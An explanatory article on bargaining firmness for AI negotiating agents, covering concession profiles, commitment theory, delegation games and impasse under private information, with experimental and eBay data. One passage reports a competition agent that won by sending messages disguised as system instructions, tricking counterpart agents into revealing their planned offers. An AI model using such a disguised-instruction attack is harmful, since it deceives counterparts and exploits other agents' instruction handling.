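# How firmly AI agents should bargain for the people they represent

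## What bargaining firmness is and what it trades off

Automated negotiation is the use of software to agree prices, contracts and other terms on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. The human or machine that negotiates for the principal is the delegate, and the other side is the counterpart, which may well use a delegate too. Computer scientists have run yearly tournaments between negotiating programs since 2010, and companies now use such programs with real suppliers. Fortune (2021) reported that Walmart was a customer of Pactum, which sells negotiating chatbots, and that the shipping group Maersk was trying the software. According to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025), by the summer of 2025 Walmart's system was settling restocking terms for low-margin goods without human approval. Maersk kept a human expert to approve the final agreement,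 and the telecoms company Vodafone had a partly autonomous system negotiating maintenance contracts.

Anyone who deploys an AI agent to bargain on someone's behalf has to decide how readily it concedes. An agent that concedes easily gives its principal's money to the other side, and counterparts may learn to press it. One that rarely concedes gets better terms when it reaches a deal, but it fails to reach one more often.

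### The basic terms, on one price

Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating over a factory. The buyer could build a new one for 30 million euros, so it should pay no more than that. The seller has another offer worth 12 million, so it should take no less. These figures are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each should accept rather than walk away. The example comes from *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023), which studied failed negotiations in an experiment with 173 people in Germany.

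Every price between 12 and 30 million leaves both sides better off than no deal. That range is the zone of possible agreement. A party's surplus is what it gains compared with no deal. At a price of 20 million, the buyer gains 10 million and the seller 8 million. The two surpluses add up to 18 million at any price inside the zone, so haggling over the price only moves money from one side to the other. An impasse, a negotiation that ends without agreement, would lose the entire 18 million.

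Sometimes, though, an impasse is the right outcome. If the seller's other offer had been 35 million, no price would have suited both sides, and any deal would have cost one of them money. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five language models trade goods with one another, and deliberately gave 200 of the 600 product listings no zone of possible agreement. As a seller, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted a losing price in 2.3% of these cases, and in 11.5% when the buyer was o3, a stronger OpenAI model. Mertes and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experienced human negotiators often preferred a bad agreement to an impasse. A low impasse rate can therefore be a sign of weak bargaining, and interpreting it requires knowing how often a worthwhile deal was possible.

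### Firmness in four parts

Firmness is how little a negotiator moves from its demands in response to pressure, argument or the passage of time, within the limits its principal set. It has at least four parts, which together make up a firmness profile, although people talk about it as a single scale from soft to tough.

The *walk-away point* is where the delegate ends the negotiation. In a one-off deal it would normally equal the principal's reservation value, but a principal can set it tighter. A factory buyer who would pay up to 30 million but tells its delegate to walk away above 26 million gives up every deal between 26 and 30.

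The *opening demand* is the first number proposed in a negotiation. For a seller, Bergemann and colleagues measure it as a multiple of the lowest price the seller can accept.

The *pace of concession* is how much the delegate gives up each round. A convenient measure is the fraction of the remaining distance to the reservation value that it gives up. For example, a factory seller with a floor of 12 million that drops its price from 30 million to 21 million has given up half of that distance.

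The fourth part, *which issues are held*, matters only when the parties are negotiating over more than price. A tenant, for example, might hold firm on the move-in date but give way freely on the length of the lease.

A negotiator can be firm in some of these parts and soft in others, so a single label like "firm" or "soft" may not describe how it bargains. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 as a seller opened at 3.04 times its cost, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any of them, giving up 55% of the remaining distance per round.

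Conventional negotiating software makes the separation explicit. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) had nine kinds of program negotiate with each other in a simulated freight market. On a route with an average price of $2,000, the lowest price a carrier would accept was $1,850 and its target was $2,150. The simplest program also had separate numbers for how far below the target to open, how large to make its first concession and how quickly later concessions shrank. A designer can change any of these numbers without changing the others.

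### Tone, patience, skill and stubbornness

A negotiator can be firm without being hostile, and the factory experiment varied firmness while keeping the seller's manner constant. Each participant played the buyer in an online chat. The seller was the experimenter, who followed a script in the same polite, businesslike tone throughout and varied only the size of the concessions. When the seller matched each of the buyer's concessions in full, 14.0% of negotiations ended in impasse. When the seller returned only a quarter of each concession, 68.2% did. When the seller made three full and three quarter-size concessions, the rate was around 30%, whichever set came first. Small concessions thus led to more impasses despite the polite tone, and buyers who received them reported more anger. The exact rates probably would not carry over to a real sale, because participants received the same 15 euros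 whatever happened, so walking away cost them nothing, and the script stated in every round how much each side had just conceded.

Friendliness and pushiness also vary separately in language models. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents closed more deals but claimed less value in each, while dominant agents claimed more per deal. One successful entry, "Therapist 2.0", combined the two. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that its instructions put rapport above everything else, then told the agent to use all it had learned from listening to get as much value as possible out of the deal.

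Patience is also distinct from firmness. A buyer who offers 20 million once and then leaves is completely firm but has no patience, while one who stays for ten rounds and raises its offer in each is patient but soft. The usual measure, which Bergemann and colleagues use, is the average number of rounds before a negotiation ends. It doesn't separate patience from firmness, because slow concessions by either side also raise the average.

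Bargaining results also depend on skill, such as working out one's own limits correctly, reading the counterpart and spotting a trade that helps both sides. Two strong results in the competition of Vaccaro and colleagues show little about firmness. The best all-round agent owed its success to preparation. Before bargaining, it analysed its role, ranked the issues and fixed its price limits, and it reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations while claiming more value than 93% of entrants. Another agent claimed the most value of all by cheating. It sent messages disguised as system instructions, which got its counterparts to list their planned offers, including the final one.

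Earnings aren't a reliable measure of skill either. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply-chain deals, the old and small model GPT-4o-mini made irrational deals 11.8% of the time and failed to reach a deal 15.4% of the time. It was a sloppier negotiator than the much newer GPT-5.2, yet its expected profit as a buyer was higher, at $2,782 against $2,059.

The last and most costly confusion is to treat rejecting a worthwhile final offer as firmness. O'Reilly's *Tough versus Soft Negotiators*, a textbook extract, describes the tough negotiator as someone who demands much, concedes little, holds out to the end and often rejects offers inside the bargaining zone. The first three habits are firmness, but the fourth may be firmness or a mistake, depending on when it happens. A factory buyer can sensibly refuse 25 million in the second round if it expects the price to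 fall, but it gives up 5 million if it refuses that price when there will be no further offer.

Many participants in the factory experiment seem to have made that mistake. A seller who starts at 31 million and returns a quarter of every concession will drop below 30 million once the buyer has moved by more than 4 million. A buyer who had gone from 11 to 19 million would have ended up with a price of 29 million, still less than the 30 million cost of building a factory. The simplest program in the freight tournament has a rule that prevents this mistake. It holds out for a good price at first, lowers its standard as time runs out, and on its last turn accepts any offer no worse than its worst acceptable price.

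### What more firmness buys

Studies of human negotiators fairly consistently find that firmness involves a trade-off. Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014), in *Being tough or being nice?*, pooled 34 studies of bargaining over a fixed amount and found that a hard line earned more money than a soft line but left worse relations. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, combined 90 studies of opening offers. Compared with moderate offers, ambitious ones improved the agreed terms by 1.14 standard deviations, a very large effect, but led to fewer deals (an effect of 0.42) and less satisfied counterparts (0.40).

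The gain from better terms looks much bigger than the loss from failed deals, but the first estimate rests on 187 measured effects and the second on only 13. Petrowsky and colleagues also note that researchers can measure terms only when the parties reach an agreement, and that earlier studies often left out impasses. To weigh the gain against the loss, a principal needs to measure both in the same unit.

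### The one-offer example

Suppose a deal creates a surplus of 1 to divide, and the delegate can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It demands a share *x* for its principal, which leaves 1 − *x* for the counterpart. The smallest share the counterpart will take is *m*. The delegate does not know *m* and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

The counterpart accepts if 1 − *x* ≥ *m*, and the probability of that is 1 − *x*. With no deal the principal gets nothing. On average, then, it can expect

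*x*(1 − *x*).

The slope of this expression, 1 − 2*x*, is zero at *x* = 1/2, so the best demand is half the surplus. This demand earns the principal 1/4 of the surplus on average and ends in impasse half the time.

| Demand *x* | Chance of impasse | Principal's average share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.16 |

In the factory case, a seller who knows only that the buyer's limit is between 12 and 30 million should ask for 21 million and expect to fail to sell half the time.

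Being too soft can hurt the principal as much as being too firm, since a demand of 0.2 gives the same expected earnings here as a demand of 0.8. The curve is also fairly flat near the top. A delegate that asks for 0.4 instead of 0.5 lowers its principal's expected earnings by only 4% and reduces its impasse rate from 50% to 40%.

The result depends heavily on the counterpart. If *m* were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2, the best demand would still be 1/2, but every counterpart would accept it, whereas in the previous case it led to impasse half the time. This is a good reason to distrust any judgement of firmness based only on the demand.

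The example's biggest omission is probably the second offer. A seller who can lower the price in steps learns what each buyer will pay, since buyers with a high limit may accept early and the others can accept later. Bergemann and colleagues think this is why o3 could open so high and still, as a seller, close 95.6% of the negotiations in which a worthwhile deal existed. A buyer who sees the pattern, however, can wait for the price to fall. The example also assumes that the delegate really will walk away after a refusal, an ability that the economist Thomas Schelling argued can win better terms. It assumes that the counterpart accepts anything above *m*, which many of the buyers in the factory experiment did not do. It also has only one issue to negotiate, no later meeting in which a reputation could matter, and no third parties who suffer from an impasse.

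### One setting for thousands of negotiations

In a purchasing department staffed by people, nobody really chooses how firm the department is. Some buyers are tougher than others, and the same buyer is tougher on some days, so their misjudgements partly cancel out. A software delegate uses the same profile in every negotiation. HumanProgress cites a book by the supply-chain researchers Remko Van Hoek and Mary Lacity for the claim that one bot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. If all of those were like the one-offer example, the best demand for the principal would produce about 1,000 impasses, and a slightly wrong setting would err in the same direction 2,000 times.

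An agent's level of firmness can also become unsuitable without anyone changing it. One carrier program in the freight tournament had learned to bargain in isolated one-to-one negotiations, and de Avila-Armenta and colleagues stopped its learning before the contest began. When carriers were scarce, it beat all eight of its rivals. When shippers were scarce, the share of negotiations in which it ended up with a load fell from 62% to 16%. Shippers ranked the carriers they had agreed prices with from cheapest to most expensive, and the program's training had not prepared it for rivals bidding for the same loads.

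## Commitment: why a delegate who cannot yield can win

The one-offer example assumed that the delegate would walk away after a refusal. But a refused delegate usually has a good reason to come back with a better offer, since a smaller share is worth more than nothing, and a counterpart who expects this can refuse and wait. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) proposed that the negotiator solve this problem by destroying its own ability to make the better offer. A step that penalizes or prevents retreat from a demand is called a commitment.

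The argument reappeared in Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled having the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory, then seeing it in practice during five years of work on foreign aid and military negotiations.

### A buyer who cannot pay more

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer announces a limit of $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe this, because the buyer would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house.

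Now suppose the buyer makes a legally binding bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if it pays more than $16,000. At $16,000 the buyer still gains $4,000. At any higher price it would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so it would do better to walk away. Once the seller has seen the bet, it must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

The bet works because the seller can see it, the buyer cannot get out of it, and the buyer made it before the seller could make a similar bet against accepting less than $19,000. It also works because the seller is still free to accept $16,000 and prefers that to keeping the house. Schelling compared this last condition to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which asks who was last able to prevent an accident, and a successful commitment leaves that chance with the counterpart.

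A delegate can replace the bet in two ways. One is to have rigid instructions. If a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for months, the seller gains nothing by arguing with the agent. A requirement that others approve the deal afterwards can have a similar effect. The other way is to have different incentives from the principal. An insurance company's threat to sue over a car accident is more believable than the driver's, because the company has to think about its reputation in later cases. Incentives can also weaken a delegate. Schelling noted that some agents' rewards depend more on reaching a deal than on its terms, so they lose more from an impasse than from a bad price.

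The basic claim has some experimental support. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, cite an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) in which one person proposed a division of money and another could only accept or reject it. Either side benefited from sending a delegate whose incentives the other could see. It is less clear whether the argument describes real disputes. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the confrontations over Cuba and Vietnam that he used to illustrate the theory. Schelling did warn that commitments are hard to establish, and that neither party may know exactly how strong a commitment is.

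### When the instructions are secret

Suppose the buyer drops the bet and sends a delegate with secret orders to refuse anything above $16,000. The seller can't see the orders and asks for $18,000. The delegate walks away, and the buyer misses a purchase that would have left it $2,000 better off. The buyer would have done better with secret orders to accept $18,000. A seller who can follow this reasoning will expect flexible orders, so the buyer gains nothing by secretly giving tough ones.

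Katz (1991) showed in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts have no commitment value under certain conditions. The Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no party could do better by changing only its own strategy, are the same as if the principals had bargained in person. The result requires that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, a clause meant only to motivate the agent or share risk with it can also commit the agent. *Unobserved Delegation* also describes cases in which secret delegation benefits the principal. The benefit depends on whether the delegate receives orders or incentives, whether the situation repeats, and how likely the counterpart is to find out.

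Secrecy alone can help if the counterpart has to guess how tough the delegate is. Lamprecht and Thum (2022), in *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, studied delegates who were on average no tougher than their principals but whose exact preferences nobody else knew. To illustrate with the house, suppose the seller would take as little as $15,000 and can make one final offer. If it faced the buyer in person, it would ask for $20,000. If it faces a delegate whose limit is equally likely to be $19,000 or $21,000, it can ask for $19,000 and be sure of a $4,000 gain, or ask for $21,000 and gain $6,000 half the time, which averages $3,000. So it asks for $19,000, and the buyer saves $1,000.

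The trick stops working if the uncertainty is too great. Once the two possible limits are more than about $1,700 above and below $20,000, the seller does better to gamble on the higher price. Half the negotiations then fail, and in the other half the delegate pays more than the house is worth to its principal.

### When the principal can change its mind

Schelling also saw a weakness in the bet. The seller can find the third party and offer it a modest sum to cancel, threatening otherwise to sell the house for $16,000. The third party would collect nothing from that sale, so it should take the money. Such a bet therefore protects the buyer only if the third party is hard to reach or is known never to renegotiate.

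A delegate's own principal is usually much easier to reach. If the principal can change the delegate's orders at any moment, the counterpart can hold out until it does. Bester and Sákovics, in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, modelled a seller whose intermediary could interrupt the talks to renegotiate its contract. The intermediary still had some commitment value because renegotiating took time, so a principal that can change its orders instantly should expect little protection from them.

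### When both sides commit

In Schelling's example, the first party to commit wins. But if the buyer and seller bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before receiving the other's. If the buyer then can't pay more than $16,000 and the seller can't accept less than $19,000, they lose a sale that both wanted.

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, showed that sensible negotiators may not avoid this risk. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, restates the model in a slightly simpler form. Two parties announce demands for shares of a surplus of 1. If the demands add up to more than 1, each party learns privately what it would cost to back down. With probability *q* the cost is more than the entire surplus, so the party is stuck. Otherwise the cost is zero. Each party is tempted to demand a lot, in the hope that it will be stuck and the other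 won't. For every *q* there is an equilibrium in which the deal fails with probability *q*² because both parties are stuck. If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a starker result in 2008. In their model, as Dutta describes it, each party's attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability no matter how much it demands, so both demand everything. If each attempt works half the time, a quarter of negotiations fail, and each party gets 0.375 on average instead of the 0.5 from an equal split.

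The fixed probability matters a great deal, because in practice a greedy demand often makes it harder for the counterpart to give in, which hurts the party making it. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models this effect by making backing down more costly the further a party has to retreat. Suppose the cost is half the amount conceded, and the seller has demanded 0.7. If the buyer also demands 0.7, the seller can accept the remaining 0.3, which means conceding 0.4 at a cost of 0.2 and keeping 0.1. If the buyer demands 0.8, the seller would have to concede 0.5 at a cost of 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 it would receive. Leaving later rounds aside, the seller will refuse, so the buyer's higher demand has committed the seller to holding out.

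This gives both sides a reason for restraint. In Dutta's 2011 model, when costs can vary continuously and both parties learn them almost exactly before deciding whether to yield, impasse disappears in some cases, such as when both face the same cost. In the 2023 model, parties who can always renegotiate an inefficient plan agree immediately. So the risk of a clash depends on the kind of commitment, and it is greatest when a commitment holds equally firmly no matter how extreme the demand is.

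People seem more careful than the bleaker models suggest. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students divide 12 euros in pairs, changing partners in each of 16 rounds. One student proposed a division and received 2 euros if the deal failed. The other could accept or reject it, and received nothing if it failed. In two versions of the game, the second student could first make a binding public commitment to a minimum share. A purely selfish player should have committed to 10 euros, leaving the proposer at most the 2 euros they could get anyway. Nobody did, and the average commitment was about 6.4 euros. When proposers could commit too, both sides gathered around the equal split. By the late rounds, the versions with commitments lost almost no money to failed deals, while the version without them still lost a significant amount.

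Twelve euros has an obvious midpoint, however, and the parties to a supply contract may disagree widely about what is fair. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a less reassuring 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues. Proposers conceded more when the responder's commitment was credible, so committing helped responders. But responders committed in the same way whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to, which suggests that the danger of a clash had little influence on them.

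### Choosing a firm delegate

Principals face the same problem earlier, when they choose whom to send. *Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones, 1989) models two parties who each pick a negotiator with the eventual bargain in mind. In the main case, unless the parties have identical tastes, both send someone whose tastes differ from their own. One party may gain from this at the other's expense, but often both end up worse off than if they had bargained for themselves.

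In a simple example, two principals have a surplus of 1 to divide, and each deploys either a firm or a flexible delegate. A firm delegate demands 0.7 and never lowers its demand. Two flexible delegates split the surplus equally, and a flexible one accepts 0.3 from a firm one. Two firm delegates get nothing.

If both principals start with flexible delegates, either can raise its share from 0.5 to 0.7 by switching to a firm one. If the counterpart is already firm, switching is a mistake, because it turns 0.3 into 0. The best choice therefore depends on how common firm delegates are. Let *p* be the share of principals who deploy them, and suppose nobody can tell which kind they will meet. A firm delegate earns on average

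0.7(1 − *p*),

and a flexible one earns

0.3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 − 0.2*p*.

Firm and flexible delegates have equal expected payoffs when *p* = 0.4, meaning 40% of delegates are firm. Below that share, principals gain by switching to firm delegates, and above it they gain by switching to flexible ones. At 40%, two firm delegates meet and fail to agree in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of negotiations. Each side's expected payoff is 0.42, compared with 0.5 if everyone were flexible.

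By the same calculation, if firm delegates demand any share *x* between 0.5 and 1, the balance is at *p* = 2*x* − 1, and each side expects 2*x*(1 − *x*).

| Firm demand *x* | Share of delegates that are firm | Failed negotiations | Each side's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 16% | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 36% | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 64% | 0.18 |

Greedier demands make firm delegates more common, even though they cause more damage when two firm delegates meet. A flexible delegate who meets a demand for 0.9 gets only 0.1, so its principal has little to lose by choosing a firm one instead.

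The failures in this example occur because each principal chooses a delegate without knowing the other's choice. If one principal could deploy a firm delegate and prove it before the other had chosen, the other would send a flexible one. Every negotiation would then succeed, although the shares would be 0.7 and 0.3. Visible contracts can also support fairer results. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed that when everyone knows the delegates' contracts, any efficient outcome of the game, meaning one that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off, can be made the only equilibrium. If the example allowed contracts more flexible than "always demand 0.7", those outcomes would include the equal split.

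### Commitment in software

A program with a hard price limit is in some ways an ideal committed delegate. It doesn't get tired or embarrassed, and if the limit is in ordinary code outside the language model, no argument can change it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* suggests that two routine engineering choices could act as commitments, though it leaves this for future research. One is a cap on the number of rounds, and the other is an automatic check that blocks any deal with too little profit. A counterpart that knows about the check has to offer terms that pass it to get a deal.

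Software could also be easier to inspect than a human negotiator. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* argues that computer systems may be much better at showing each other how they work, and at making commitments that depend on what the other side does. But showing the seller a prompt like "the house is worth $20,000 to us, but try for $16,000" would destroy the buyer's position. The buyer needs to reveal the binding limit without the reservation value behind it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents in tasks such as refund disputes and medical bills, measures how much such a slip harms the agent's result. Its counterparts follow fixed rules for changing their concessions in response to what an agent discloses, so researchers can replay the same negotiation with and without the disclosure.

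Conditional commitments might save some of the deals that firm delegates lose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that keep their usual demands but "renegotiate" when those demands would clash, moving to an outcome that is better for both. For any given pair of programs, renegotiating cannot leave either principal worse off. But principals may respond by choosing firmer programs. Suppose two firm delegates in the example above now settle for 0.2 each instead of nothing. Being firm is less risky, so the share of firm delegates rises from 40% to 67%, and each side's average falls from 0.42 to 0.37. If principals adjust this way, the fallback helps only if it gives each side more than 0.42.

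An AI agent's instructions are also less visible to the counterpart than they may seem. A principal can show the counterpart one prompt and run another, and the counterpart can't check in an ordinary chat. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment in which people dividing a sum of money could claim to have left the decision to someone else, and the recipients couldn't verify it. A significant number made the claim falsely. A counterpart has similar reason to doubt a message that "this agent has no authority to go above $16,000" unless a third party can confirm it.

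The bigger weakness is probably that an agent is easy to replace. Schelling's board of directors could not meet for months, but a company can stop an agent and start another with a higher limit in seconds. A counterpart that knows this can reject the final offer and wait for the next agent. To prevent this, the principal would have to make the limit slow to change or give someone else control of it, for example by having an outside platform lock it for a day. But if the seller had already locked in a minimum of $19,000, neither principal could save the deal until one of the locks expired.

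## Private information: why some impasse cannot be avoided

Bets and rigid instructions cause impasse by stopping a negotiator from accepting a deal it would otherwise want. But negotiations also fail when nobody has committed to anything. The delegate in the one-offer example failed half the time because it didn't know the counterpart's limit. More rounds, a mediator or cleverer software might save some of the lost deals, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly ordinary conditions no procedure can save all of them.

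### The theorem

A seller owns one object and a buyer may want it. Both care only about the object and their average gain in money. The theorem needs four conditions:

- **Private values.** Each party knows its own reservation value. About the other's it knows only the range and how likely each part of the range is. Any value in the range is possible, and the two values are independent of each other.
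- **Overlapping ranges.** The buyer's value may turn out to be higher or lower than the seller's, so a worthwhile deal may or may not exist.
- **Voluntary participation.** Each party, knowing its own value, must expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away.
- **No outside subsidy.** The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

Under these conditions, if both parties look after their own interests, no procedure will lead them to trade in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and in no other case.

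A procedure here can include any number of rounds, messages and go-betweens. The proof covers every such procedure because a mediator could replace any of them. The mediator would ask each party for its value in confidence, work out how someone with that value would have bargained, and carry out the result. Lying to the mediator would be like bargaining as someone with a different value. The party could already have done that in the original procedure and chose not to. So if no mediator can get honest answers and also complete every worthwhile trade, no other procedure can complete every worthwhile trade either.

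To see why the mediator fails, suppose both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the mediator has the two sides trade at the midpoint of their reported values whenever the buyer's is higher. If the buyer is honest, a seller whose true value is 0.4 gains 0.09 on average by also being honest. If the seller reports 0.6 instead, it loses the sale to any buyer whose value is between 0.4 and 0.6 but gets 0.1 more from every buyer above that, and its average gain rises to 0.12. The buyer can gain in the same way by reporting too low a value. When both sides misreport, some deals that would have benefited both don't happen.

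The mediator could remove the temptation by paying the seller the buyer's reported value and charging the buyer only the seller's. Neither party could then improve its own price by lying. But the seller would receive more than the buyer paid. The difference would equal the entire gain from the trade, and someone outside the deal would have to supply it, at an average cost of 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would work in this case.

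Under the overlap condition, the theorem applies only when the two sides are unsure whether any deal is possible. If everyone knew that the factory seller from earlier would accept some price below 15 million euros and that the buyer would pay at least 20 million, a fixed price of 17 million would always work, even if neither side knew the other's exact limit.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem also requires values to be spread over the whole range. In an example they give, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each equally likely, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) relaxes the theorem's assumption about money by letting the value a person puts on the object depend on how much money they have, and finds cases in which fully efficient trade is possible.

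### How much is lost in the uniform case

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a procedure now called a double auction. The buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade.

Let *s* be the seller's value and *b* the buyer's, both again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the equilibrium where each side's price rises in a straight line with its value, the seller asks for

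(2/3)*s* + 1/4

and the buyer bids

(2/3)*b* + 1/12.

The highest bid is therefore 3/4. A seller who raises its ask *a* slightly gains half the increase on every sale that still goes through, but loses its profit of *a* − *s* on each sale that no longer goes through. These two effects balance when *a* − *s* = (3/4 − *a*)/2, which gives the seller's formula. The buyer's formula follows in the same way.

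The bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value *b* exceeds the seller's value *s* by at least 1/4. A seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though both would have gained at a price of 0.5.

A quarter is a large gap on a scale from 0 to 1. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's in half of all pairs, but it does so by at least 1/4 in only 9/32 of them. So 43.75% of the worthwhile deals fail. The loss in money is much smaller, because the failed deals are the ones with the least to gain. The average gain falls from 1/6 to 9/64, a loss of about 15.6%. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better on total gains in this case. Some do a good deal worse:

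| Procedure | Worthwhile deals that fail | Possible gains lost |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction (best possible) | 43.75% | 15.6% |
| Seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer | 50% | 25% |
| Broker runs the trade for maximum profit | 75% | 50% |

The last row comes from Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis of a broker who controls the only channel between the parties. Such a broker earns most by blocking every trade with a surplus below 1/2. A company that hosts negotiations between AI agents and keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives would face the same incentive.

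### How often real negotiations fail

The largest public record of bargaining comes from eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets a buyer propose less than the listed price. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) examined 25.4 million of these negotiations from 2012 and 2013, when each side could make up to three offers. Only 45% ended in agreement.

That figure doesn't show how many worthwhile deals failed, since many of the buyers may have been unwilling to pay the least the seller would accept. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, tried to separate worthwhile deals that failed from deals that were never possible, using 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products. They couldn't observe anyone's reservation value, but offers put limits on it. A buyer who offers $150 for a phone presumably values it at $150 or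 more. They combined such limits with mild assumptions, for example that buyers who open higher tend to value the item more.

For one popular phone, buyers and sellers agreed 27.6% of the time, although a worthwhile deal existed at least 50.8% of the time. At least 46% of the worthwhile deals therefore failed. This minimum failure rate was 37% for the median product and ranged from 18% to 54% across all products.

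The unavoidable share depends on how the values are spread, and real values needn't be anything like uniform, so the closeness of the 37% to the double auction's 43.75% doesn't show that eBay users do about as well as anyone could. Larsen (2020) shows how misleading this comparison can be in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, which uses about 265,000 negotiations between businesses at American wholesale used-car auctions. When the top bid falls short of the seller's secret minimum price, the auction house has the top bidder and the seller negotiate. The auction bids reveal how buyers value the cars, and the sellers' reactions to the top bid narrow down what they would accept.

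For cars sold by dealers, 35.4% of negotiations failed. In about half of these failures, or somewhat more, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These lost deals cost 17% to 23% of the possible gains, which is close to the 15.6% lost in the uniform example, but here nearly all of the loss was avoidable in principle. Most sellers' values were far below most buyers', so the ranges overlapped only slightly. The best procedure that the theorem allows would therefore have lost just $9 to $59 per negotiation, out of possible gains of at least $2,442. Actual bargaining lost a further $377 to $1,123.

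Stubbornness may not explain all of the avoidable part. Larsen points out that the parties may have settled into an inefficient equilibrium, that alternating offers may be a poor procedure, and that the ideal procedure requires knowing everyone's likely values, which no real auction house does. Better handling does recover some deals. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied used-car negotiations that a third party mediated by phone, and found that the best mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst. The best mediators helped the parties agree faster and didn't push those who disagreed to keep going. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, report that when eBay's German site began to let users attach messages to their offers, the chance of success rose by 7% for those who did.

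In eBay negotiations that ended when the seller rejected the buyer's second offer, sellers had lowered their price by an average of $5.64 per offer, compared with $13.37 when they accepted it. Buyers had raised their offers by more in the failed negotiations than in the successful ones. This looks like firmness on the sellers' part, but a seller who really couldn't go lower would have behaved the same way, so the offers alone don't show whether these sellers were too firm.

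### Unavoidable and excess impasse

An evaluator who writes both parties' reservation values into a test can sort every failure to agree into one of three groups. If no price suited both sides, walking away was a success. If a worthwhile deal existed but even the best procedure would have missed it, the impasse was unavoidable. If the best procedure would have reached the deal, the failure counts as excess impasse.

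In the uniform case, 100 meetings between the best possible pair of negotiators would end on average in 28 deals and 72 failures. There is no worthwhile deal in 50 of the failures, and the other 22 are unavoidable if each agent bargains in its own principal's interest. A 72% impasse rate is therefore the best such agents can achieve, though a developer who saw it would probably conclude that they were far too firm. Agents could lower the rate to between 50% and 72% by demanding less than is in their own principals' interest, which a company might want if it owned both sides of the trade. To bring the rate below 50%, at least one agent would have to accept deals that lose its principal money.

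Now suppose both agents become slightly firmer, with the seller asking for 0.05 more than before and the buyer bidding 0.05 less. They trade only when the surplus is at least 0.4, and deals fall from 28 to 18 in every 100 meetings. The 10 excess failures lose 19.6% of the possible gains, while the 22 unavoidable ones lose 15.6%, because the deals lost to excess firmness have a larger surplus on average. It therefore makes sense to measure impasse by the surplus lost as well as by the number of failures.

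Excess impasse can persist even when nobody makes a mistake. The double auction has another equilibrium in which every seller asks for 1 and every buyer bids 0. They never trade, and neither side can gain by softening unless the other does too. An evaluator could measure how much of the excess comes from firmness by rerunning the same pairs of values with a softer profile on one side and everything else unchanged. Bergemann and colleagues' mix of listings, some with a possible deal and some without, suits this test.

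### Could AI agents reveal their limits?

AI agents could perhaps avoid the problem by instantly telling each other their reservation values, if they were willing to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI agents will bring new ways to overcome private information, but it expects that as they become more capable, the main obstacle will be their incentive to keep information private.

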